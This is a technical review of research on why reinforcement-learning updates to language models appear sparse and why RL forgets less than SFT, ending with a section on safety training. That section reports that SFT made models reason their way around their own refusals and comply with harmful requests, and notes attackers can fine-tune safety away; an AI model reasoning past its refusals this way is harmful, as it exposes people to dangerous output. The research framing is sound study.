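Miahi and Belilovsky measured this effect in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. They trained five models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on mathematics problems for 400 steps of GRPO. At each step, about 99 percent of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99 percent kept the same bfloat16 value.

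Miahi and Belilovsky also show that weight sizes and the learning rate $\eta$ predict most of this sparsity. With its default settings, Adam normally moves a weight by about $\eta$ per step and never by more than about $10\eta$. At a learning rate of 0.000003, the largest possible step is 0.00003, which is too small to reliably change the stored value of any weight above roughly 0.008 in magnitude. Most weights in these models are larger than that. They predict from the weight sizes alone that 95 to 98 percent of the weights will look unchanged after one step.

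The limit on Adam's step holds for any loss and any data, not only for RL, so a single SFT step at the same learning rate should look almost as sparse. Using fresh samples also makes little difference to sparsity. When the trainer reused answers from a model version up to 31 steps old, more than 98.5 percent of the weights still looked unchanged after each step. Those answers came from a recent version of the same model, though, so reusing them departs much less from on-policy training than using a teacher's answers does.

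### The same training in other number formats

If rounding produces the sparsity, the number of weights that change should depend on the numerical format, even when the training is the same. *SparseRL-Sync* reports a comparison of formats for single updates in a GRPO run on a model with 30 billion weights.

| Number format | Weights changed by one update (%) |
|---|---|
| float32 (master copy) | 99.46 |
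| float16 | 2.43 |
| bfloat16 | 0.61 |
| 8-bit floating point | 0.07 |

Float16 has three more bits of precision than bfloat16, so its values are generally eight times closer together, and about four times as many weights change. The share of weights that changed in bfloat16 was nearly the same across five kinds of RL, including training on multi-step tasks. In models with 8 to 671 billion weights, at least about 98 percent of the weights looked unchanged after each update.

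But rounding the master copy in different ways doesn't change the training itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated a training run in float32. The resulting model performed identically, and its weight updates had no sparsity. They also found that every training method they tried, including SFT, produced full-rank updates.

The same training can reach the same performance while changing practically every weight, which is the clearest evidence that RL does not need sparse updates. It also means that counting changed weights in float32 would no longer distinguish RL from SFT, since both would be near 100 percent.

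The sparsity of a published bfloat16 model is still real, though, because the file contains the rounded values. A weight that looks unchanged in the file is unchanged, so whatever the model learned from RL must come from the weights that differ. The float32 run shows that the set of changed weights can be different without any loss of performance.

### Why the changes stay hidden for a whole run

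Rounding explains why one step changes so few stored values, but it doesn't by itself explain why most of them are still the same after hundreds or thousands of steps. The master copy keeps the small change from every step, so these changes could add up.

Whether they do depends on their direction. With a learning rate of 0.000001, 400 steps in the same direction move the earlier weight of 0.02 by 0.0004, which is more than three times the gap between neighboring bfloat16 values. If each step is as likely to go up as down, the typical net movement is only $\sqrt{400} = 20$ steps, or 0.00002, about a third of what it takes to change the stored value. This example is simplified, since real Adam steps vary in size and their directions are not coin flips.

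There is some evidence that SFT and RL differ in this way. *Do We Need Adam?*, by Mukherjee and colleagues, compared the current gradient with Adam's running average of earlier gradients at step 50 of an SFT run and an RL run on the same 1.7-billion-weight model. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in RL. The SFT steps were therefore adding up, while the RL gradient was nearly unrelated to the earlier ones. The comparison covers one step in one pair of runs, which used different data as well as different losses, so it suggests a mechanism but doesn't establish it.

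The learning rate also affects how quickly the changes become visible. When Zhu and colleagues raised it in an RL run, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. In practice, it can't be raised much. Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO runs became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005, so at the rates that work for RL, most steps are too small to show up in bfloat16.

PPO trains a critic, the network that predicts the baseline, alongside the policy, so their updates can be compared within a single run. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model with PPO and AdamW, about 12 percent of the policy's weights changed, compared with 61 percent of the critic's. The critic had ten times the learning rate and learned to predict numbers instead of generating text. Either difference could have made its update denser, but the result shows that training a network in an RL run isn't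 enough to make its update sparse.

The missing experiment is SFT on outside answers at RL's learning rate, with the same optimizer, number format and number of steps. Mukherjee and colleagues came close with the SFT run for their gradient comparison, which used the same learning rate and batch size as the RL run. But they report optimizer statistics from that run, not the share of weights that changed. Without such a test, we can't say how much of the usual gap between SFT and RL comes from the source of the answers and how much from the size of the steps.

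### The Three-Gate Theory

Zhu and colleagues accept that bfloat16 makes updates look sparser but argue that it can't be the whole cause. Their training program accumulates changes in float32, so persistent small steps would eventually show. They conclude that RL must consistently change some weights more than others, and trace this to the pretrained model. Their Three-Gate Theory describes three influences on an update: a limit on how far the outputs can move, the geometry of the pretrained weights, and numerical precision.

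**The KL gate.** An RL step reweights answers that the model already gives, so it should change the output distribution only a little. Zhu and colleagues turn this into a limit on the weights. For a small change $\Delta$ to the weights,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\theta+\Delta}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}F\,\Delta$$

where the matrix $F$, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to changes in the weights. If the divergence is at most $K$, and $F$ has a strength of at least $\mu$ in every direction the update can take, then approximately

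$$\lVert\Delta\rVert_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

For example, suppose a model has one weight, $w$, and refuses with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$. At $w=0$ it refuses half the time, and $F$ is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. If a step is allowed to change the outputs by a divergence of at most 0.01, the weight can move by at most about $\sqrt{0.02/0.25} \approx 0.28$. An increase of that size would raise the refusal rate from 50 to 57 percent.

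The limit holds even without a KL penalty, because GRPO, PPO and similar methods also restrain each step by clipping the ratio between new and old token probabilities. In a run with clipping but no penalty, Zhu and colleagues found that the divergence from the starting model rose steadily but stayed bounded. Their theory is consistent with the experiment in which removing the penalty changed sparsity by only one percentage point. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise found that on-policy training without a penalty changed the model's outputs less than training on answers from outside the model did.

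The inequality is a weak explanation of sparsity, though. It limits a single step, not a whole run. It also requires $\mu$ to be above zero, so it sets no limit on changes that don't affect the network's outputs, such as doubling one matrix and halving the next. Most importantly, it restricts the length of the update but not how many weights change. An update of length 0.02 could change one weight by 0.02 or ten thousand weights by 0.0002 each.

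The second part of the theory, the **geometry gate**, concerns where the update goes. A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are its singular values, and the directions with the largest singular values are its principal directions. Zhu and colleagues argue that changes along the principal directions would disturb the outputs most, so a step that must keep the outputs nearly the same will tend to follow other directions.

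They use two standard results about matrices. If training adds $\Delta W$ to a matrix $W_0$, then no singular value $\sigma_k$ can change by more than the strength of $\Delta W$, and the space of the $k$ strongest directions can rotate only by a limited angle $\Theta$:

$$|\sigma_k(W_0+\Delta W) - \sigma_k(W_0)| \;\le\; \lVert\Delta W\rVert_2 \qquad\qquad \lVert\sin\Theta\rVert_2 \;\le\; \frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2}{\sigma_k(W_0)-\sigma_{k+1}(W_0)}$$

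In the models examined, RL left the singular values almost unchanged and rotated the principal directions only slightly, while SFT changed both much more. One comparison used SFT and RL versions of the same 14-billion-parameter model with similar mathematics scores, so the difference can't be explained by how much mathematics each had learned alone. Singular values were also stable in RL agents and in models trained with DPO and SimPO.

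But the two inequalities hold for any update, so a small enough random change will also leave the singular values and principal directions nearly intact. Stable spectra therefore show that the RL updates were gentle. Showing that RL *avoids* the principal directions would require comparing its updates with random or SFT updates of the same size.

In a second test, Zhu and colleagues examined individual weights. They approximated each matrix using only its strongest directions and called the largest entries of the approximation its principal weights. RL changed fewer of the principal weights, and more of the smallest weights in the original matrix, than chance would predict. Most of the principal weights that did change were also among those smallest weights.

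This agrees with the theory, but rounding would produce the same pattern. Entries that are large in the approximation tend to be large in the matrix itself, and rounding to bfloat16 can erase small changes to large weights. Even if every weight moved by the same amount, the update in the stored file would still seem to avoid principal weights. Measuring the overlap in the 32-bit master copies, by the size of each change, would help separate the two explanations.

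**The rotation experiment.** To test whether geometry causes the pattern, Zhu and colleagues altered the starting weights of Qwen3-4B-Base without altering what the model computes. In an attention layer, one matrix produces intermediate values and another, $W_O$, turns them into the layer's output. The team multiplied both by a rotation $R$. If $C$ is the result of attention before the output matrix, the two rotations cancel:

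$$(C R)\,(W_O R)^{\top} = C\,R R^{\top} W_O^{\top} = C\,W_O^{\top}$$

They did this in two layers, and in one of them they also shuffled the attention heads, the parallel units that make up the layer. Then they ran RL and compared the positions of the weights that changed with those from a run on the original model. The overlap fell to chance level in the two altered layers but remained high in the others.

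Zhu and colleagues call this strong causal evidence that the geometry of the pretrained model causes the pattern. The result shows that where the changes occur depends on how the starting weights are arranged, but it doesn't rule out the simpler possibility that the sizes of the weights decide where changes become visible, because a rotation changes those sizes too. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns the pair (0.02, 0.0005) into about (0.0138, 0.0145). Before the rotation, one step of 0.000003 could visibly change the second weight. Afterward, either weight needs about ten such steps in the same direction to change visibly.

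Under either reading, the experiment bears on the question of localization. The original and rotated layers compute the same function and receive the same kind of training, yet the weights that change in one match those that change in the other no more often than chance would predict. Which weights change therefore depends partly on how the network happens to represent its calculations.

The last part of the theory, the precision gate, is the rounding described earlier. Zhu and colleagues think rounding makes an existing preference for some weights look like sparsity by hiding small changes to the others. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute more of the sparsity to rounding and small learning rates. Results from *SparseRL-Sync* fit either view. By the tenth update of its GRPO run, about three quarters of the weights that changed had also changed in an earlier update. Each update changed roughly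 0.6 percent of the weights, so random choice would produce an overlap of at most about 6 percent. The repetition could come from a preference built into the model, or from a supply of small weights that repeatedly change enough to survive rounding.

### Changing the optimizer

Adam's design affects sparsity as well, because dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has no such adjustment. It multiplies the gradient $g_t$ by the learning rate and subtracts the result:

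$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,g_t$$

SGD usually trains language models poorly, but Mukherjee and colleagues found that it works well for RL with verifiable rewards. They compared it with AdamW on Qwen3 and Llama models, mostly using GRPO. The table gives their results on mathematics, programming, and RLVE, a collection of synthetic problems that get harder as training proceeds. Effective rank is the share of an update's directions needed to account for 99 percent of its squared magnitude.

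| Model and task | Unchanged with AdamW (%) | Unchanged with SGD (%) | Effective rank with AdamW (%) | Effective rank with SGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 91.30 | 99.99 | 88.5 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 91.09 | 99.94 | 87.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, programming | 92.01 | 99.94 | 87.9 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, RLVE | 86.69 | 99.84 | 87.0 | 25.6 |

The reported share of weights that SGD changed was 0.02 to 0.46 percent across all experiments, although the first row of the table is slightly lower. SGD and AdamW produced similar average scores over six benchmarks with answers of up to 8,000 tokens. The 8-billion-weight model averaged 70.0 with SGD and 69.5 with AdamW, and the smaller model averaged 56.8 with SGD and 58.2 with AdamW. In programming, SGD was ahead by more than 8 points when each model had one attempt per problem.

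The benchmark tables compare the optimizers with each other but not with the starting model, so they don't show how much either version learned. Learning did matter in these runs, since SGD earned lower rewards when its learning rate was too small. Some benchmarks are also so short that a few lucky answers could shift the average. The results are therefore better evidence that the optimizers perform about equally than that either one is better.

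Two other optimizers helped identify the cause. SGD with momentum, which averages past gradients but doesn't adjust the step for each weight, also left 99.99 percent of the larger model's weights unchanged in the mathematics runs. RMSProp, which adjusts the steps but doesn't average the gradients, left 86.5 percent unchanged. The per-weight adjustment therefore accounts for most of the difference.

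Mukherjee and colleagues explain this by rounding. They trained their models in bfloat16, and they suggest that Adam enlarges small updates that would otherwise be lost to rounding. They ran SGD with a learning rate of 0.1, and they calculated that AdamW in effect multiplies most weights' gradients by between 1 and 10. For the same gradient, SGD would therefore move most weights only a tenth to a hundredth as far as AdamW.

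So the tiny counts don't mean that 99.9 percent of the weights had no gradient. They are also hard to interpret because the team again used a fixed tolerance of 0.00001, which misses one-step changes in small weights, where SGD's small updates are most likely to show up. A bitwise count could be considerably higher, though the large difference between SGD and AdamW would probably remain.

Arithmetic also partly explains the lower rank of the SGD updates. An update that changes 0.01 percent of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix changes about 1,700 entries, so its rank can't exceed about 1,700, or 41 percent of the maximum. The measured rank is 26 percent, so the strongest changes seem to be more concentrated than the number of entries alone requires.

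The SGD study supports the view that rounding and step size determine how sparse an update looks, but it also shows that sparsity is not only a product of how researchers count changed weights. When a model runs in bfloat16, changes held only in its 32-bit master copy can't affect its answers. If the benchmarks also ran in bfloat16, as is usual, the trained model's scores depended entirely on changes large enough to alter a stored value. RL can therefore achieve much the same result with a very small visible update as with one a hundred times larger. The float32 run by Shenfeld and colleagues shows that it can also do so with a dense update.

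### Zero gradients or small ones

The explanations conflict most directly over the weights that never appear to change. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) described about 70 percent of the weights in the PRIME run as untouched, and they read a change between checkpoints as evidence of a non-zero gradient. But they inferred this from saved bfloat16 values, which are the same whether a weight had no gradient or moved too little to change its rounded value.

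Direct measurements suggest that the gradients are small rather than zero. Miahi and Belilovsky found non-zero gradients for about 99 percent of weights, and *SparseRL-Sync* found that almost all weights changed in their master copies. Neither study measured the PRIME run itself, but a different result there would be surprising. In 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues themselves wrote that gradients would very probably not be sparse with unlimited precision, and that the sparsity comes from near-zero updates that rounding suppresses.

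With that settled, most of the other explanations are compatible. The learning rate and optimizer set the size of each step, and the training data influence whether successive steps add up or cancel. The number format then determines which net changes are large enough to store, and changes to small weights are more likely to be stored. The main open disagreement is whether the geometry of the pretrained model has any effect beyond determining which weights are small. Zhu and colleagues believe it does. The stripes they found across training runs may be evidence of this, but rows or columns of small weights could also produce stripes.

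The finding that holds up is that RL, as developers normally practice it, changes most weights very little, often by less than bfloat16 can record. It isn't yet clear how much of this comes from training on the model's own answers.

This weakens the inference from sparse updates to localized behavior. Shenfeld and colleagues gave the bfloat16 and float32 versions of their model the same training, and both performed equally well, but only the bfloat16 version had sparse updates. If sparse updates showed that a behavior sits in a small part of the network, the skill would be localized only in the bfloat16 version. It is more plausible that the skill is about equally localized in both.

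## Generalization and forgetting: is sparsity the reason RL does better?

Sparse updates might explain why RL-trained models often do better than SFT-trained ones, even though sparsity doesn't show where in the network a skill is located. On this view, RL changes fewer weights, so the model keeps more of what it already knew.

"RL generalizes better" has two meanings in this research. Some studies train a model on one version of a task and test it on another, for instance with different rules. Others measure retention, which is how much of its old ability a model keeps after learning something new. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that many comparisons of SFT and RL measure only retention. Retention alone doesn't show generalization, because a model that gets no further training keeps all its old abilities without learning anything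 new.

### New versions of a trained task

The slogan for RL's advantage is the title of a paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They took a Llama model with 11 billion weights that can read both text and images, and trained it on two tasks. One is a card game in which the model must combine four cards into an equation that makes 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task is navigation through city streets, using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test.

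RL and SFT started from the same checkpoint, which had already had some SFT, and used equal compute. Chu and colleagues also tested changes in the images, using red cards instead of black ones and other cities instead of New York. The table gives success rates in percent, except in the rows on direction words, which give the share of correct steps.

| What changed in the test | Before | After RL | After SFT |
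|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (text) | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card values (images) | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Direction words (text) | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Direction words (images) | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Card color | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. With new card values, though, RL gained only 3 to 3.5 points, so much of the gap comes from the damage SFT did. The RL gain in the text card game also depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. The gain was about 6 points with ten rounds of checking and half a point with one. RL failed in every run that skipped the initial SFT, and it couldn't fix a checkpoint that had already had too much SFT.

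In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the SFT failure and looked for its cause. Besides the card game, they used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", then told them to use numbers or letters instead, and success fell to zero. They then built a test in which the prompt asked for numbers but the scoring accepted only the old words. A Qwen model trained with SFT succeeded on 93 percent of these puzzles. It could still solve them, but it ignored the instruction about which answers to use, which had never varied in training.

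Varying the instruction fixed the problem. When the training prompts used random words for the four moves, the Qwen model's success with three unseen vocabularies rose from zero to between 84 and 92 percent. For harder puzzles, the training answers had to include written-out reasoning. With both changes, SFT beat RL on nearly every test. On the hardest version of Sokoban, the Qwen model solved 40 percent of the puzzles after SFT and 10 percent after RL.

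This comparison makes SFT look somewhat better than it is. The RL baseline was weak, since the Llama model trained with RL solved only 43 percent of the ordinary puzzles. Lin and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint by its average score on the same tests they report. The reasoning examples came from a model already trained with RL on each task.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also used answers from an RL-trained model in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other benchmarks, covering science, planning and language. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem did worse than RL, whether the answers came from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, or from the RL-trained model.

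But RL samples eight answers per problem, so it had far more data to learn from. When Hou and colleagues gave SFT as many correct answers as RL had seen, about 39,000, it nearly matched RL. When they added 98,000 wrong answers to match RL's total, it performed as well as RL. SFT did better than RL when trained on a mixture of answers from the two models, with 90 percent from the RL-trained one. On a second base model, the best mixture and RL scored almost the same, at 42.6 and 42.5.

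Hou and colleagues think the larger datasets help because they contain more of the rare methods for solving a problem. They used a language model to label the methods in the training answers and found 138, most of them rare. Models trained on more answers used the rare methods more often on other benchmarks and solved more questions with them.

Some of RL's lead in the small-data comparison may come from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, RL scored 45.7 percent and SFT on the larger model's answers scored 1.1 percent. Random guessing would score about 10 percent, so the SFT model probably answered in a format the scoring program couldn't read.

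Ren and colleagues found that the length of training also matters. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written-out reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model was better at mathematics but had gained little elsewhere, and it had become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5 to 55.1 percent on a programming benchmark and from 44.1 to 63.3 percent on graduate-level science. Training on short solutions of mixed quality instead cut the programming score to 20.4 percent. Training on long reasoning also did little for a model with 1.7 billion weights. SFT did better than GRPO on all five reasoning benchmarks when both were run on the same problems for the same number of updates, although the two runs didn't use equal computation.

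Other groups keep the data and change how much each example counts. Wu and colleagues rewrote the SFT step as a policy gradient with a correction for rarity, and they reduce the weight of examples to which the model assigns low probability. According to Ren and colleagues, Wu's training data was of uneven quality, so the method may work partly by discounting bad examples. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) instead filters the SFT data, for models that read images. Hou and colleagues summarize its explanation as RL implicitly favoring problems of medium difficulty. This fits the fact that RL learns nothing from problems the model always or never solves.

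So the gap on new versions of a task depends heavily on the SFT data and on how long training lasts. None of the remedies is meant to make the update sparser, and some probably make it denser. Eight passes through the data should change at least as many weights as one pass, yet the model generalized better after eight.

### What predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a 7-billion-weight robot-control model on picking up a can. Stronger models supplied the SFT answers for mathematics and chemistry. RL used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the language models on six benchmarks of common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

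A run that learns more usually forgets more, so comparing one SFT run with one RL run would prove little. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings, plotted each one's new-task score against its old-task score, and drew a curve through the best trade-offs for each method. The RL curve was almost flat, so models improved at the new task while losing almost nothing on the old ones. On the SFT curve, old-task scores fell as new-task scores rose, most steeply in mathematics. SFT on chemistry produced the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, so using a larger model didn't avoid the problem.

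Studying what drives forgetting takes hundreds of runs, so they also built a toy version with a small three-layer network. They first trained the network to classify pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. For digits, it could name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct answers to a picture of a 4. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

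The toy task has many perfect solutions, as most language tasks do. RL rewarded any digit with the right parity. One version of SFT labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another split the even digits between labels 0 and 4 and the odd digits between 1 and 5. Shenfeld and colleagues used about 500 models per method to check how well different quantities predict forgetting. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for. $\pi_0$ is the model before this training and $\pi$ is the model after it.

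| Quantity | $R^2$ in the toy task |
|---|---|
| KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\Vert\, \pi)$ on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0)$ on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance for the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, strength in its strongest direction | 0.58 |
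| Change in the network's internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |

Runs from RL and both kinds of SFT fell on the same curve when forgetting was plotted against how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the starting model's. The further the answers moved, the more the model forgot, which Shenfeld and colleagues call an empirical forgetting law. The fit was looser in their language models, with an $R^2$ of 0.71.

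They then tested the law by changing the SFT labels. For each picture, they calculated the probability distribution over correct labels that was closest to the starting network's own, and ran SFT on labels drawn from it. This "oracle" SFT forgot less than RL did. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off. In the toy task, then, forgetting depends on which answers the network learns to give, and RL is one way to find answers that cause little forgetting.

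The oracle run exists only in the toy task, where the calculation is easy because there are only ten possible answers. Shenfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know the mechanism behind the law. It isn't obvious why a shift in answers about digits should damage answers about clothing.

### Why RL stays close

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to some question with probability 0.5 and three right answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Any policy that gives only A, B or C would always be right. The table compares three such policies by $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, in nats (units based on natural logarithms).

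| Policy | Wrong | A | B | C | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Right answers, in proportion | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| Only the commonest right answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Only the rarest right answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |

The cheapest option keeps the right answers in their old proportions, and this holds in general. Let $S$ be the set of right answers and $\pi_0(S)$ the starting model's chance of giving one. For any policy $q$ that gives only right answers,

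$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)\big) - \log \pi_0(S)$$

The last term is the same for every perfect policy, and in the example it is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. The first term is zero only when $q$ equals $\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)$, the starting model restricted to right answers. SFT is not biased toward this policy and moves the model toward whatever the examples contain. If the teacher always writes answer C, a model that learns this perfectly ends up 3 nats from the starting model.

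Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient converges to the perfect policy nearest the starting point, among those the model can represent. They treat each update as two steps. The first samples answers and keeps only the rewarded ones, which by the equation above gives the perfect distribution nearest the current policy. The second trains the model toward that distribution. Repeating these steps gives the result if the second step is exact or its errors shrink fast enough.

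The conditions are that the reward is 0 or 1 and that the set of policies the model can represent has a particular mathematical form. Shenfeld and colleagues note that neural networks generally don't meet the second condition.

Ordinary training also takes small steps, and this can change where it ends up. Suppose the model in the example has one adjustable score for each answer and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. The gradient for a right answer's score is its probability times the model's failure rate, which gives 0.15 for A, 0.075 for B and 0.025 for C. The most common right answer therefore gains fastest. Over many small steps, the policy drifts toward giving only A, which puts it 1.2 nats from the starting policy instead of 0.69. That is still much closer than a policy that gives only C, so the general tendency looks more reliable than the exact theorem.

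The theorem and the forgetting law also use KL in opposite directions. The theorem minimizes $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, while the law uses $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, which is infinite whenever the trained model gives zero probability to an answer that the starting model sometimes gave. It is therefore infinite for all three perfect policies in the table.

Real models don't give any answer zero probability. If the trained model gives the wrong answer 1 percent of the time and keeps the other answers in their old proportions, the law's divergence is 1.6 nats. If it gives C 97 percent of the time and each other answer 1 percent of the time, the divergence is 3.2 nats. Both directions of the divergence rank these policies the same way, and both predict forgetting well in the toy task. But the theorem doesn't prove that RL minimizes the law's divergence.

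### Fresh answers or wrong answers

Lai and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2025. As Shenfeld and colleagues describe it, RL forgets less because it learns from negative examples, which are wrong answers whose probability it lowers, while SFT trains only on answers to imitate.

To test the two ideas separately, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on the chemistry questions with four methods. GRPO used the model's own answers, both correct and wrong, while a simplified RL method used only the correct ones. SFT used correct answers from an outside source, and SimPO, a form of preference optimization, used both correct and wrong outside answers. The simplified RL method forgot about as little as GRPO, and SimPO forgot about as much as SFT. Forgetting therefore depended mostly on whether the model learned from its own answers, and little on whether it learned from wrong ones.

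In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with other tasks. They trained four Llama and Qwen models (1 to 8 billion weights) on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game, then tested each on tasks it hadn't been trained on. On the arithmetic game, SFT raised the 8-billion-weight Llama model's score by 25.5 points but lowered its average on the other tasks by 36.4. GRPO raised the score by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks.

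Chen and colleagues read Lai's explanation differently, as a claim about how the RL algorithm estimates the advantage. They tested this with REINFORCE, an older method without that estimate. Models trained with REINFORCE learned less than those trained with GRPO, but in most cases forgot similarly little. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO also made little difference, except for the Llama models trained on instruction following. Smaller steps don't seem to be the reason either, because Chen and colleagues list a starting learning rate for each model, not for each method.

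The model has to keep writing new answers during training, though. Chen and colleagues also ran SFT on correct answers the model had written before training, and the model still forgot a great deal. When they had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT reached similar accuracy with little or no forgetting.

Their results give weaker support to the forgetting law. Across the models, methods and tasks they measured, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. Squaring it gives 0.27, well below the 0.71 that Shenfeld and colleagues found for language models, although Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve rather than a straight line.

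Part of the drop may come from pooling tasks with very different scales. The SFT runs' divergence was in the hundreds or more on the arithmetic game and below 50 on general knowledge. For each model and task pair in their table, GRPO had the smallest divergence and the smallest loss.

KL divergence reliably separates RL from SFT in these runs, but the law does worse at ranking the two kinds of SFT. When the 1-billion-weight Llama model learned general knowledge, SFT on its own earlier answers had a divergence of 39 and lowered its scores on other tasks by 34.6 points. SFT on a larger model's answers had a higher divergence, 48, but lowered those scores by only 28.9 points.

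Chen and colleagues also show that RL doesn't always forget less than SFT. Their simulation represented a model's old knowledge and its new task as two peaks in a probability distribution. When the model could represent only one peak, training that mimics RL lost more of the old knowledge than training that mimics SFT. When it could represent two, the RL version moved the second peak to its target and left the first nearly intact. But when the target was far from the second peak's starting point, the RL version started to forget too.

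### Is sparsity the cause?

The most direct evidence against sparsity as the explanation is the float32 run by Shenfeld and colleagues, in which the same training produced a dense update and identical performance. They report this in one sentence, without separate figures for the new task and the old ones. "Performance" probably covers both, since the sentence appears in their search for causes of forgetting.

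Their table of predictors gives no figure for sparsity, but the weight measures it includes predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did. Large weight changes sometimes came with little forgetting, and small ones sometimes came with a lot.

A comparison across studies also suggests that sparsity doesn't prevent forgetting. When Mukherjee and colleagues used SFT to train a model on its own filtered answers, the update was sparser than in most of the RL models they counted. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of data for the SFT runs that caused so much forgetting. If those updates were about as sparse, sparsity didn't protect the old abilities. But Chen and colleagues didn't count the changed weights, and they used different models and possibly much larger steps, so this is only a suggestion. Measuring sparsity and forgetting in the same SFT runs would be an easy check.

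More likely, sparsity and low forgetting share a cause. Training on answers the model has just generated keeps its output close to that of the original model. It may also keep many weight changes too small to register in bfloat16. Sparse updates and good retention would then tend to occur together without either causing the other.

Closeness to the starting model explains less about how well a model handles new versions of a task. Lin and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to SFT, on either the KL divergence from the starting model or the squared distance between the old and new weights. On Sokoban, a moderate weight penalty raised the Llama model's success with unfamiliar move names from zero to 37–51 percent. Varying the training prompts raised it to 85–91 percent without any penalty. The strongest KL penalty helped the Llama model with unfamiliar names but did almost nothing for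 the Qwen model.

The penalties also hurt performance. The moderate weight penalty cut the Llama model's success on ordinary puzzles from 92 to 81 percent and did not help with the hardest ones. In the card game, a strong weight penalty left the models unable to solve most hands even under the original rules. A model has to move away from its starting point to learn a new method, and the penalties hinder that. Closeness is therefore a good explanation of why RL forgets less, but it only partly explains why RL sometimes does better on new versions of a task. There is no direct evidence that sparsity explains either.

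### What closeness means for safety training

Staying close to the starting model should help a model keep its existing safety behavior when developers use RL to teach it something else. Chen and colleagues measured forgetting on a set of tasks that included two safety datasets, and RL barely lowered the average score across the whole set. They don't report the safety scores separately, so the size of the effect on safety isn't clear.

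SFT can damage safety even when the training data are harmless. Ren and colleagues found that three models complied with more harmful requests after SFT on math problems with long reasoning. Before training, one of the models reasoned its way into complying, with phrases such as "for educational purposes", in 6.3 percent of its responses. That figure rose to 31.0 percent after SFT on the problems without long reasoning, and to 67.3 percent after SFT with it. The model had become better at working around obstacles, which may have included its own refusals. Ren and colleagues don't report how RL on the same problems affected safety, so this result doesn't show that RL is safer.

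When RL trains the safety behavior itself, even the nearest safe policy can be far from the original model, so behavior can still change a lot. A model that refuses half of all harmful requests has to move at least 0.69 nats on those requests to refuse every time, and a model that refuses one in a hundred has to move at least 4.6. RL may also struggle to find the nearest safe policy, because it learns from refusals that the model already produces.

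Staying close to the starting model also preserves abilities that developers might prefer to remove. In the optimal policy for RL with a KL penalty, all harmful answers with the same reward become rarer by the same factor, so their relative odds don't change. RL doesn't reward the model for losing the ability to write them. KL divergence measures changes in the model's answers, not its weights, so this doesn't show how hard the refusals are to remove.

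RL's tendency to keep a model close to its starting behavior also does not protect the model from deliberate tampering. An attacker who fine-tunes the model chooses both the data and the method, and can train it on answers as far from its current behavior as the attack requires.

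## Restricting, trimming and merging the update

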